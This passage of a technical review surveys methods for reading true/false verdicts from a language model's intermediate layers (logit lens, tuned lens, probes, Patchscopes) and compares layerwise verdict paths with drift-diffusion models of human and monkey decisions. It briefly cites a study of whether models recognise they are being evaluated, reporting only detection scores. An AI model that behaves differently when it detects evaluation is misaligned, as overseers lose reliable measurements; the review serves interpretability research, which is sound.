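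Researchers can subtract each layer's midpoint and divide by its spread, or report the AUROC, which depends only on how claims rank within a layer. With enough labelled claims, they can also estimate the odds that a claim with a given margin at a given layer is true. This puts all layers on one log-odds scale, but the odds are those of an observer who knows the margin, which may differ from the model's own.

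### Which words count as "true"

A model that accepts a claim may be about to write "True", "true", "Yes" or "Correct". Researchers can add up the probabilities in each group:

pooled margin_ℓ = log Σ p_ℓ(supporting words) − log Σ p_ℓ(refuting words)

The choice of words can reverse the verdict. Suppose a lens gives "True" a probability of 0.02, "Yes" 0.10 and "Correct" 0.01, while "False" gets 0.04, "No" 0.03 and "Incorrect" 0.01. The margin between "True" and "False" alone is log(0.02/0.04), or −0.69, so the verdict is false. Summing the three probabilities on each side gives a margin of log(0.13/0.08), or +0.49, so the verdict is true.

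Pooling also replaces the fixed direction u with a weighted average of many word directions, and the weights change with the prompt and the layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses only single-token labels in its layer-by-layer analysis of yes-or-no questions because pooling changes both the calibration and the absolute scale. The choice of word list can have a large effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether models recognise that they are being evaluated. With one set of words, the Jacobian lens had a median AUROC of 0.531, close to chance. With an extended set, scored as a difference between word lists, it had 0.717.

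A margin can also look decisive when both answers are very improbable. If "True" has a probability of 0.00002 and "False" 0.00001, the odds are two to one, but almost all the probability belongs to other words. In a task about family relations, Curth and colleagues guard against this by tracking the total probability of all 14 permitted answers. They also record whether the correct answer ranks first in the whole vocabulary or only among the permitted answers.

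Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, used the logit lens to follow verdicts on whether news articles were real or fake. They ran into the same problem, because the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of an answer. The models answered A or B, and the researchers randomised which letter meant "real" because language models tend to favour A whatever it stands for.

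### Three effects that came mostly from the wording

In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) read verdict words directly from intermediate layers, which few studies have done. They applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and added up the probabilities of supporting words such as "correct", refuting words such as "wrong" and "myth", and hedging words such as "unclear". They left out "yes", "no" and "not" because these scored high everywhere in pilot tests. They took all readings at the second-to-last token of the prompt and analysed layers 22 to 30.

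The first experiment had three conditions with 20 prompts each. In the conflict condition, an authoritative source stated a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that ... is". In the false-belief condition, a user expressed belief in a common myth, and the prompt continued "Based on my belief, the answer to whether ... is". In the control condition, the model had to complete plain facts, such as the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

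There seemed to be three effects. Refuting words were up to about 50,000 times (4.7 orders of magnitude) more probable under conflict than in the control. Their probability then fell by a median of 2.4 orders of magnitude towards the last layer, as though the model had formed a verdict and suppressed it. Under false belief, hedging words outweighed refuting words in all 20 prompts, which looked like lasting uncertainty.

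However, the conditions also differed in grammar. A sentence ending in "the claim that X is" naturally continues with a word like "false" or "correct", while one ending in "the currency is" continues with "the euro". Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with matched templates. When the weaker source confirmed the fact in otherwise identical wording, refuting words were still 2.4 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more probable than in the control. Conflict itself added only about one order of magnitude, with marginal statistical significance. When users stated true beliefs in the template for myths, the model hedged just as much.

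When the researchers let the model continue each conflict prompt for 12 tokens, the supposed suppression disappeared, and the model stated an explicit verdict in 17 of 20 cases. The earlier decline may be due to where the reading was taken. At the second-to-last token, the next word is the end of the prompt, not the verdict, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the last few layers in Claude shift from intermediate content to predicting the next word.

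### What survived the matched templates

Grammar that invites a judgment raises the probability of "correct" and "wrong" together, so much of its effect cancels in a ratio. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues computed the balance

B = log₁₀(refuting) − log₁₀(supporting)

This is the pooled margin with its sign reversed and in powers of ten, so a B of +1.57 corresponds to a margin of about −3.6. With identical templates, the conflict and agreement conditions were far apart:

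| Layer | B, sources conflict | B, sources agree | Separation | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | +1.57 | −0.84 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| 25 | +1.72 | −1.58 | 3.30 | 2.48 |
| 28 | +0.93 | −1.42 | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| 30 | +0.70 | −0.94 | 1.65 | 2.35 |

At layers 23 to 26 the separation was about three orders of magnitude, and the sign of B identified 18 of the 20 conflict prompts and 17 of the 20 agreement prompts. The scale problem also appears in the table between layers 25 and 30, where the raw separation halves but hardly changes relative to the spread among prompts. Someone who looked only at B would conclude that the verdict weakens, even though the two conditions remain almost equally easy to tell apart.

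The result reflects the evidence in the prompt more than the facts. The claims were true in both conditions, yet B favoured "false" whenever the last source denied them, and the model often went on to call them false. The belief prompts come closer to testing factual truth. In those prompts, myths shifted B towards refutation by 0.6 to 1.0 orders relative to true beliefs, at every layer. But the myths and true beliefs were different statements in the same template, and a well-known myth may evoke the word "myth", which was on the refuting list, because the two often appear together.

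These results come from one small model and 20 prompts per condition, and the nine layers are not independent confirmations because they were all read on the same prompts. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues did not alter any activations, so they cannot say whether the internal balance causes the answer. They also did not test whether a plain margin between "True" and "False", a logit lens or a probe would have worked as well.

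Their controls are relevant to other uses of the Jacobian lens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity in the readouts and found no sign that the model treated a false statement in its prompt as false. A low count could mean that the model accepts the statement, or that the text gives little occasion to judge anything.

### How well the readouts agree

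In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the logit lens against other readouts while models wrote out solutions to reasoning problems. After each step, they tested whether the correct answer was already readable from the residual stream. Over 8,864 steps, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed 75.6% of the time at middle depth and 74.7% at the last layer. In nearly all the disagreements, the answer was readable only with Patchscopes.

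Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it may miss an answer but seldom shows one that isn't there. The figure for the last layer complicates this, because at that layer the logit lens reproduces the model's own next-word probabilities and so cannot have misread them. Either the vector contained an answer that the model was not yet about to write, or the extra processing in the Patchscopes run computed the answer. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

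The logit lens and a tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and task. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the tuned lenses were fitted on only 30 problems, and a lens with so little training may stay close to the logit lens if it starts there. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, switching to tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no prompts also had no significant effect on the results, but the paper calls this check exploratory because it used a single training run.

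Li and colleagues also intervened by subtracting the direction of the answer token from the residual stream. For one 32-billion-parameter model on a planning task, this switched the final answer between right and wrong in 11 of 20 problems. On hard science questions, it had little or no effect. They tried four strengths and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At the highest strength, the procedure reverses the component along that direction at nine times its original size, and some outputs broke down into repeated fragments. Part of the effect may therefore be general damage. None of these checks involved a verdict on whether a claim is true.

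### Controls for a layerwise verdict

A study that reads truth verdicts from intermediate layers needs at least the following:

- True and false claims in the same sentence template, including negated ones, because a readout can mistake negation for falsehood.
- The total probability of the answer words at each layer, and a repeat of the analysis with different words or swapped labels.
- A zero point and a spread for each layer, estimated from claims outside the test.
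- A second readout that does not share the first one's training target. For probes, this should come with tests on new topics and a comparison probe trained on shuffled labels.
- The text that the model actually goes on to write.
- An intervention that transfers the supposed verdict from one prompt to another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give a simple example with cities: copying the layer-20 vector for "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changed the model's prediction from Rome to Paris.

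## How do verdicts change between the first layer and the last?

Measured answers take four rough paths through the layers. A steady rise starts early and never turns back. In a late switch, the margin stays near zero, or on some default answer, until well past the middle of the network. A reversal clearly favours one answer in the middle layers and ends on the other, while a flat path never moves far from zero. This table uses invented margins for a true claim in a 32-layer model:

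| Path | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Late switch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Reversal | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Flat | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Few of the measurements involve a true-or-false verdict on a factual claim. Researchers have mostly used exam questions with four options or choices between two words, and their readouts differ, so margins from different studies are not on the same scale.

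### Finding the options first

A margin between "True" and "False" means little until both words are likely answers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied when the permitted answers to a question become likely in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models four tasks with fixed answers: answering questions from MMLU, a standard exam with options A to D, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising paraphrases. At every layer, they used the tuned lens to rank the whole vocabulary and noted where the permitted answers ranked. The paper extends its conclusions to true/false questions, but none of the four tasks involves judging whether a factual claim is true.

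The permitted answers usually reached the top of the ranking within the first half of the network, and the later layers selected among them. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading option on the exam questions kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average right up to the last layer. The leading answer for a text whose correct label is "negative" could therefore switch late even if no layer had detected anything positive in the text.

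Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two stages without relying on a lens. They saved the vector at the answer position while the model judged a text's sentiment, then put it into the same layer while the model answered an exam question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the change came at about the depth where the lens first ranked all the permitted answers above every other token. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late, partly because "neutral" ranked near the top on the sentiment task although it was not an option.

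On ordinary Wikipedia text, the tuned lens mostly shows very common words in the first layers. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at layer 1 were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret these early predictions as the model's own statistical guesses. They retrained the lens with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and the word still dominated. But the tuned lens may be partly responsible, since it tends to default to typical text in early layers. The logit lens shows mostly rare words in those layers.

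Facts become readable in later layers than function words. When Gupta and colleagues asked models for facts with one-token answers, the answer first emerged around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama3-8B, while words such as "the" and "of" reached the top rank around layer 5. A truth verdict might need fewer layers than recall, since the claim already names the country or city and the model only has to recognise it.

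Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, show a similar delay. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones, and *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) treats the best match among the answer options as that head's choice. The questions had six options, with F standing for "I don't know". In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer model, all 28 heads in the first layer chose A whatever the question. As many as 25 heads chose F at 43% of the model's depth, but almost none did by 70%. On a question that the model answered correctly, the right option became the most common choice at 68% of depth and had 22 heads at 82%. When the model was wrong, the choices of its late heads typically remained split. The peak for F could reflect uncertainty, or a tendency to attend to the end of the list, where F appears.

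### When a tempting answer leads

Hu and colleagues drew their tempting wrong answers from several kinds of question. They paired the capitals of 62 countries and US states with another city. In 42 pairs, the other city was the largest in that country or state, such as Chicago in Illinois. The other 20 pairs had no such tempting alternative, as with Marseille for the capital of France. They also used 19 animals, including a whale to be classified as a mammal or a fish, 40 professions with a cue to the person's gender, and 192 short logical arguments that were either valid or invalid. In 48 of the arguments, the logical answer conflicted with people's prior beliefs. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to read 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and found similar patterns with the tuned lens in the models that had one.

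They defined two measures. Let D_ℓ be the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one at layer ℓ, in a model with L layers. The time to decision is

TTD = min{ℓ* : D_ℓ ≥ 0 for every layer ℓ from ℓ* to L}

If the model never favours the correct answer, TTD is L. The paper's formula has "max" where this one has "min", which must be a mistake. For every correctly answered question, the last layer meets the condition, so the maximum would be L. The paper describes TTD as the layer at which the model "begins consistently preferring the correct answer", which is the minimum.

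The second measure, change of mind, uses the lowest point on the path, m = min_ℓ D_ℓ:

CoM = 0 if m ≥ 0

CoM = min(0, D_L) − m if m < 0

CoM is how far the path falls below zero at its lowest point, minus how far below zero it ends. In the four layers in the table above, the reversal has a CoM of 1.1 and a TTD of 24. A path that sinks to −1.1 and ends at −0.4 has a CoM of 0.7, even if it favours the wrong answer throughout. The steady rise and the late switch both have a TTD of 8 and a CoM of 0, because a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 1.8.

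Change of mind, like time to decision, was generally higher on questions with a tempting wrong answer, except on the professions and the logical arguments. The second exception matters here because "valid" or "invalid" is the closest thing in the study to a truth verdict. On the capitals, the tempting city led at every depth in the smallest model, GPT-2, and the real capital did in the largest, Llama-3.1 405B. OLMo-2 13B, where the lead reversed, fell between them. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest change of mind with or without a tempting answer, while the largest models settled earliest. An exploratory study by Hu and Franke (2024), *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, had already suggested that intuitive answers lead in early layers even when the final answer is correct.

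The difference in time to decision (TTD) is hard to interpret because a model that favours the wrong answer at every layer gets a TTD of L, the same as a model that favours the right answer only at the last layer. If tempting questions cause more errors, they will raise the average TTD without slowing any decision. The decision layer avoids this problem because it is measured against the model's final answer, right or wrong.

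Word frequency could also explain part of the early lead. Large cities appear more often in text than small ones, so "Chicago" has an advantage over "Springfield" before the network has processed the word "capital". In the comparison questions, the more common name is often the right answer, as with Paris and Marseille. The middle layers may therefore show a reversal on one set and a steady rise on the other only because they favour familiar names. People who name Chicago may be making much the same mistake, but the early answer would not be a considered judgment in either case.

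### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

One way to remove a general leaning towards one word is to subtract it. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, used 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in something that flips the answer, such as a "not", while the two candidate answers stay the same. The measure at each layer is a difference between two margins:

DiD_ℓ = margin_ℓ(context a) − margin_ℓ(context b)

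Suppose one context says that a valve is open and the other says that it is not, and the candidate answers are "yes" and "no". At a middle layer, the margins for "yes" might be 1.0 and 1.6. Both favour "yes", which could be a bias of the readout, but subtracting the second margin from the first cancels any bias the two contexts share and leaves −0.6. If the final margins are 3 and −2, the final difference is +5. Deng defines the wrong-dip as the size of the largest difference with the opposite sign to the final one, between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. In this invented case it is 0.6.

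Deng measured the dip in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family. In this study, "wrong" means contrary to the model's final output. This is nearly always the same as incorrect, because the models were right on at least 97% of pairs.

The size of the dip depended heavily on the readout. A tuned lens fitted on similar sentences shrank it, and one fitted on general text brought it back. Deng therefore repeated the measurement with a form of Patchscopes, transplanting mid-layer vectors into a neutral prompt. Across the twelve Qwen2.5 models, these vectors pushed the output towards the wrong word, so the dip was more than an artefact of the lens. In Llama-3-8B, however, the logit lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant only 0.023, so using the logit lens alone would have greatly overstated the reversal.

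Deng also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. By the transplant measure, this further training added almost nothing to the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but added 0.14 at 3 billion and 0.18 at 32 billion. It added 0.06 in Mistral-7B and reduced the dip by 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. The newer Qwen3-8B also showed a slight reduction, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. So the dip depends on how a developer trained the model, and size alone does not predict it.

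Deng calls the correction a "late rescue", though the last depth at which the difference has the wrong sign averages 34% in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 55% to 59% in the 32-billion-parameter models. When Deng removed everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%, so most pairs did not need those layers. As the theory predicts, the failures were concentrated among items with large dips. The model's answer changed on 11% of the third of items with the largest dips and on none of the third with the smallest. On 200 further pairs, which tested who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. Those pairs also had larger dips than the negation-style ones, so the effect is not specific to the word "not".

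In the most informative experiment, Deng tried to remove the dip by fine-tuning models on the correct answers, either alone or with an added penalty whenever the logit lens showed a lead for the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the model's depth. The table shows the dip by the transplant measure, which the penalty did not use.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | Answers plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
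| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% in the smaller Qwen model and by 70% in the larger one, while training on answers alone made it larger in both. Both kinds of training brought accuracy on new items to between 99.6% and 100%, so nobody could have noticed the larger dip from the models' outputs. These results show that a transformer doesn't have to temporarily prefer the wrong answer on such questions. The penalty also made the 7-billion-parameter model more robust. After Deng compressed its middle layers, it kept an average accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 87.2% for the version trained on answers alone.

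### Matching the words before applying "not"

Probes let researchers study truth more directly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer of two Llama models and two Gemma models. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The inputs were plain statements with no question attached, and each probe used its layer's vector at the final full stop.

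Probes trained on simple claims such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Llama3-8B could recall a fact only at much deeper layers. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the same probes to negated claims, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false claim above the true ones. They ranked negated claims correctly only from the middle layers.

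To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used two directions in the residual stream that Bürger and colleagues had described in 2024. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, separates statements by τ. The polarity-dependent direction, t_p, separates them by the product τ·p:

| Statement | True or false | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_p |
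|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

The two columns agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those cannot distinguish the two directions. At layer 7, t_p accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated.

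Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes capture sentence polarity and other surface features. The sign in the table's last column is positive whenever the statement mentions Paris together with France, with or without a "not". This suggests, more specifically, that the early layers may represent that the city and the country belong together, and that only later layers apply the negation. People in a hurry make a similar mistake when they judge "a bird is a robin" to be true.

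A probe trained on affirmative claims would thus show a steady verdict on "Paris is in France" and a reversal on "Paris is not in Australia". Late processing of "not" isn't enough to explain Deng's dip. If the "not" had no effect at a middle layer, the margins in Deng's two contexts would be equal and their difference would be zero. A negative difference requires the change in context to shift the layer's margin in the wrong direction.

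The layer at which truth becomes readable also depends on how much work it takes to check a claim. True and false claims about one city, or about two cities joined by "and", were separable in early to middle layers. Sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 became separable much later, and so did claims that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. When the list had only two cities, the claims were separable early, probably because the model could check each city without counting. For the simple factual claims, probes from different late layers pointed in similar directions, while those from early layers did not. A researcher who applies one late-layer direction to the whole network may therefore find a late switch that partly reflects this change in direction.

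### After reading a wrong answer

Steady rises appear most clearly in Marín (2026), *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, though the set-up makes them hard to interpret. Marín wrote 300 questions on transport, medicine and finance and appended either the right answer or a wrong one, such as "911" or "999" for an ambulance in the United States. At each layer, Marín used the logit lens to compute

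κ_ℓ = p_ℓ(correct) / [p_ℓ(correct) + p_ℓ(wrong)]

The log-odds are log[κ/(1 − κ)], so κ = 0.5 corresponds to a margin of zero.

After a correct answer, κ rose steadily from 0.50 to between 0.77 and 0.90 about 80% of the way through the layers. After a wrong answer, it fell to 0.08 in both LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, a margin of about −2.4, and to 0.32 in StableLM-2 1.6B. Marín calls the fall "active suppression" and argues that the models retrieve the right answer and then suppress it.

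A simpler explanation is that the later layers merely favour the word that the model has just read. Marín took the reading after the model had processed the answer, when it was predicting what follows "911" or "999". Favouring the word just read would produce much the same results for both kinds of answer. Marín acknowledges that the models reinforce that word, and compares this to confirmation bias. The experiment also included 52 neutral questions on which neither answer was factually better. A fall of the same size on those would have supported the simpler explanation, but Marín pooled all the categories when reporting the wrong answers.

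The fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, is the only flat case in these studies. Its κ stayed at 0.50 for both right and wrong answers, and a probe could not distinguish them. Marín suggests that factual processing appears only above a certain size, but acknowledges that differences in architecture might be responsible. However, StableLM-2 is barely larger and was not flat, and Marín reports that the Qwen2 probe had only a "single valid layer". Even a model with no information about emergency numbers should have different activations after reading two different answers, so a numerical fault seems at least as likely as a missing ability.

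The probes in the other three models were most accurate well before the last layer. In LLaMA-2 13B, accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones peaked at 85% about a third of the way through the layers and fell to 76% at the last one. In each of the other two models, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Marín notes that none of these declines is statistically significant by itself.

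### How common each path is

The only large count comes from Rana (2026), *The Shape of Wisdom*, which followed 3,000 MMLU questions through three instruction-tuned models for a total of 9,000 paths. Rana describes each path with three quantities. If s_ℓ(o) is the score of option o at layer ℓ, they are

state: δ_ℓ = s_ℓ(correct) − the highest s_ℓ among the wrong options

motion: g_ℓ = δ_{ℓ+1} − δ_ℓ

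boundary distance: |δ_ℓ|

The last of these shows how close the model is to changing its answer. Rana's code, which is on GitHub under the same title (account gut-puncture), classifies a path as stable if δ stays at least 0.3 away from zero over the last eight layers. The percentages below are calculated from Rana's counts.

| Model | Stable, correct | Stable, wrong | Unstable, correct | Unstable, wrong |
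|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 15.9% | 53.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.1% | 6.8% | 43.7% | 38.4% |
| All three | 19.0% | 12.2% | 42.1% | 26.7% |

More than two thirds of the answers were still unsettled in the last quarter or so of the network. Rana concludes that correct answers are often unsettled. The paper does not compare the accuracy of stable and unstable answers, but it can be calculated from the counts. Over all three models, stable answers were correct 60.9% of the time and unstable ones 61.2%, so settling early had no overall relation to being right. The models differed sharply, though. Stable answers were correct more often than unstable ones in Llama-3.1-8B (70% vs. 54%) but much less often in Qwen2.5-7B (45% vs. 76%).

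These categories do not match the four paths exactly. A steady rise counts as unstable if its margin is only 0.2 at one of the last eight layers, and a reversal counts as stable if it finishes before those layers. With four options, a model with no information about a question would rank the correct one first only a quarter of the time, so δ usually starts below zero and has to rise above it for the answer to be right. True-or-false questions should produce fewer such crossings, because the chance with two options is a half.

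Rana also deleted parts of the text to test whether the margin responds to the content of a question. Deleting passages that supported the correct answer lowered the margin by 2.92 on average, and deleting distracting passages raised it by 2.18. Shuffling the labels among the passages reduced the difference in effect between the two kinds of passage from 5.09 to 0.48.

Reversals are harder to count because Hu and colleagues and Deng report only their average size, which could reflect small dips on most questions or large dips on a few. Neither study covers the opposite case, where the middle layers have the right answer but the model ends with a wrong one. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) documents this case in models that process both images and text. When the image and text conflicted and the final answer was wrong, the late layers had often overridden a correct answer, and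 in 85% of these cases the model had shifted towards the text. Predictions also changed abruptly at similar depths on questions without a conflict, where late processing seemed to refine the answer. A late change of verdict is therefore not enough to show that a model has abandoned the right answer.

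## Do transformer layers accumulate evidence as the drift-diffusion model assumes?

No published study appears to have fitted a drift-diffusion model, or a related model, to a transformer's truth verdicts across layers. We can still check the drift-diffusion model's assumptions against what researchers know about transformers. An ordinary transformer has no random noise, its layers may not all add evidence at the same average rate, and it doesn't stop when the evidence reaches a bound.

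### Where the noise could come from

Running the Agadir claim through a model twice produces the same residual stream, apart from tiny rounding differences. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly treats each transformer layer as a deterministic function of the previous layer's output. A chatbot may pick its next word at random from the final probabilities, but this happens after the last layer. A transformer's margins can therefore differ only between claims, or between wordings of one claim.

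This points towards the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each path is straight and only its start and rate are random. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) draws the starts from a uniform distribution and the rates from a normal one. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) notes that leaving out noise along the path simplifies the mathematics and speeds up fitting. In a transformer, the claim and its wording would set the start and the rate, and the layers would then continue the path without adding randomness.

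The ballistic model cannot produce a margin that starts positive, dips below zero and recovers, because its paths are straight lines and the difference between two straight lines can change sign only once. Deterministic paths need not be straight, however, and a crooked one can look random to anyone who sees only part of the state. Two claims may both have a margin of 0.5 after layer 14 but different margins after layer 15, because the rest of their residual streams differ. A diffusion model can treat that difference as noise, and s would then measure how much the margin leaves out.

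Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, built a model of this sort for the whole residual stream. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran several thousand of them through a 24-layer version of GPT-2, and recorded the last token's vector after each layer. They then predicted the vector at a later layer t + τ from the vector at layer t:

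x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

The matrices R and Λ rotate and stretch the vector the same way the whole cloud of vectors rotates and stretches between the two layers. The random term w is the error of this linear prediction. It looked Gaussian with a mean of zero, and clouds of simulated paths closely resembled the real ones. Sarfati and colleagues stress that the real paths are "completely deterministic", so w does not represent randomness in the transformer itself.

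The equation from Sarfati and colleagues has a drift and a diffusion term, but it involves no choice between answers and no threshold. Its noise also differs from that of the decision model, in which every layer adds the same variance. In GPT-2, the variance of the noise, w, grew by about 20% per layer. It depended only on the layer being predicted, not on how many layers ahead the prediction was, whereas independent noise should make a prediction ten layers ahead much worse than a prediction one layer ahead. When the researchers reset the network's weights to random values, the vectors moved along nearly straight, parallel paths and the equation no longer held, so GPT-2 must acquire the pattern in training.

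### Whether the drift is constant

Each layer has its own weights, so there is no reason to expect layers 5 and 25 to add equal amounts to the margin. A researcher could give each of the 32 layers its own drift rate, but the drift-diffusion model could then fit an average path of any shape, so a good fit would not be evidence for the model. Its accumulation assumption is useful only if the drift is roughly constant over a long stretch of layers.

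*DeLTa* (2025) offers some support for such a stretch. It took the 50 tokens with the highest scores at the last layer and measured how well a straight line fit each token's score over the layers leading up to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the fit was good in the higher layers and poor in the lower ones. If the scores for "True" and "False" both follow straight lines, so does the margin. But a line through fewer layers tends to fit better, and a line through two points fits perfectly, so part of the improvement near the end comes from the method.

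Studies of multiple-choice questions have found something closer to a jump than to gradual accumulation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer of four language models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. They looked for the layer at which the model's eventual answer rises most in the average ranking. The table compares the share of correct answers just before this layer, at this layer, and at the end of the network.

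| Model and dataset | Layer of the largest jump | Just before | At the jump | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 25 | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions and SuperGPQA asks graduate-level ones, yet Qwen jumped at layer 25 on both. In a diffusion process with a bound, harder questions have weaker drift and take longer to reach the bound. Further training on each dataset made Qwen and Llama more accurate but didn't move the jump either. But in Llama, the hardest dataset moved the jump from layer 18 to layer 23.

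The paper describes the jump as the point where a model commits to its answer, which fits Qwen better than the other models. Even a gradual path has a steepest step, so finding one is not evidence of commitment. In Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose by another 17 percentage points after the jump. On a third dataset, MMLU-Pro, Llama's eventual answer had an average rank of only 1.97 out of 4 at the jump layer.

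*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in the average margin between the correct option and the best wrong one. The margin stayed negative through the early layers and then abruptly crossed zero, at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Until about layer 13, Llama3-8B favoured a single option whatever the question. Its choices spread across the options over the next five layers and became mostly correct only after that. As in Rana's study, a margin against the best of several wrong options is likely to start below zero even without any evidence. The two studies place the change in Qwen3-4B five layers apart, using different measures, questions and slightly different versions of the model.

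Both studies read the scores of answer labels, which may be a poor guide to when the evidence arrived. A network could compare the content of the options over ten layers and then translate the winner into a letter in one layer. The logit lens would show nothing until that layer. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe could separate simple true and false claims from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, long before layer 18, although those claims were easier than the exam questions. A jump in the label scores counts strongly against a constant drift in those scores, but evidence could still have been building up in some other form.

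An experiment with added noise suggests that the layers before the jump are important. Shi and colleagues added noise to the residual stream at different depths and found that small amounts in the early layers upset the margin, while the late layers tolerated much larger amounts. In a simple accumulator, noise of a given size changes the final total by the same amount whenever it is added. The comparison between layers is somewhat biased, though, because the spread of the vectors grows with depth, so the same noise is relatively larger in the early layers.

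### How averages can turn steps into ramps

Suppose ten claims each have a margin of 0 until a single layer raises it to 2, and one claim jumps at each layer from 11 to 20. The average margin then rises by 0.2 per layer from layer 10 to layer 20, although no claim ever has a margin between 0 and 2. A plot of the average alone would look like constant drift.

Neuroscientists have argued over the same problem in LIP neurons, whose average firing rate climbs steadily while a monkey decides. In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that on single trials the neurons jump from one level to another. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues addressed the dispute in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2023) by recording up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. They used a weighted sum of the neurons' activity to get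 one number for each moment of a single decision. The resulting traces wandered and spread apart, as diffusion paths do, instead of climbing smoothly or following the average.

Steinemann and colleagues checked three predictions, all of which carry over to verdict margins. If we count layers from the start of accumulation and ignore any bounds, the basic model implies

variance of X_i = s² i

correlation of X_i and X_j = √(i/j), for i < j

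The variance of the monkeys' traces grew over time, but more slowly towards the end, as it would with a bound. The correlations between early and late moments closely matched the theory after a correction for variance that diffusion could not explain. In the ten-claim example, by contrast, the variance rises to 1 at layer 15, where half of the claims have jumped, and returns to 0 at layer 20.

The third prediction is that early evidence adds nothing once we know a later total, because a running total already contains everything that came before. The traces 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared predicted which way the monkey would choose and how quickly. Most of this predictive power vanished when the analysis also included the trace at 550 milliseconds. Steinemann and colleagues attribute what remained to having recorded only a fraction of the relevant neurons.

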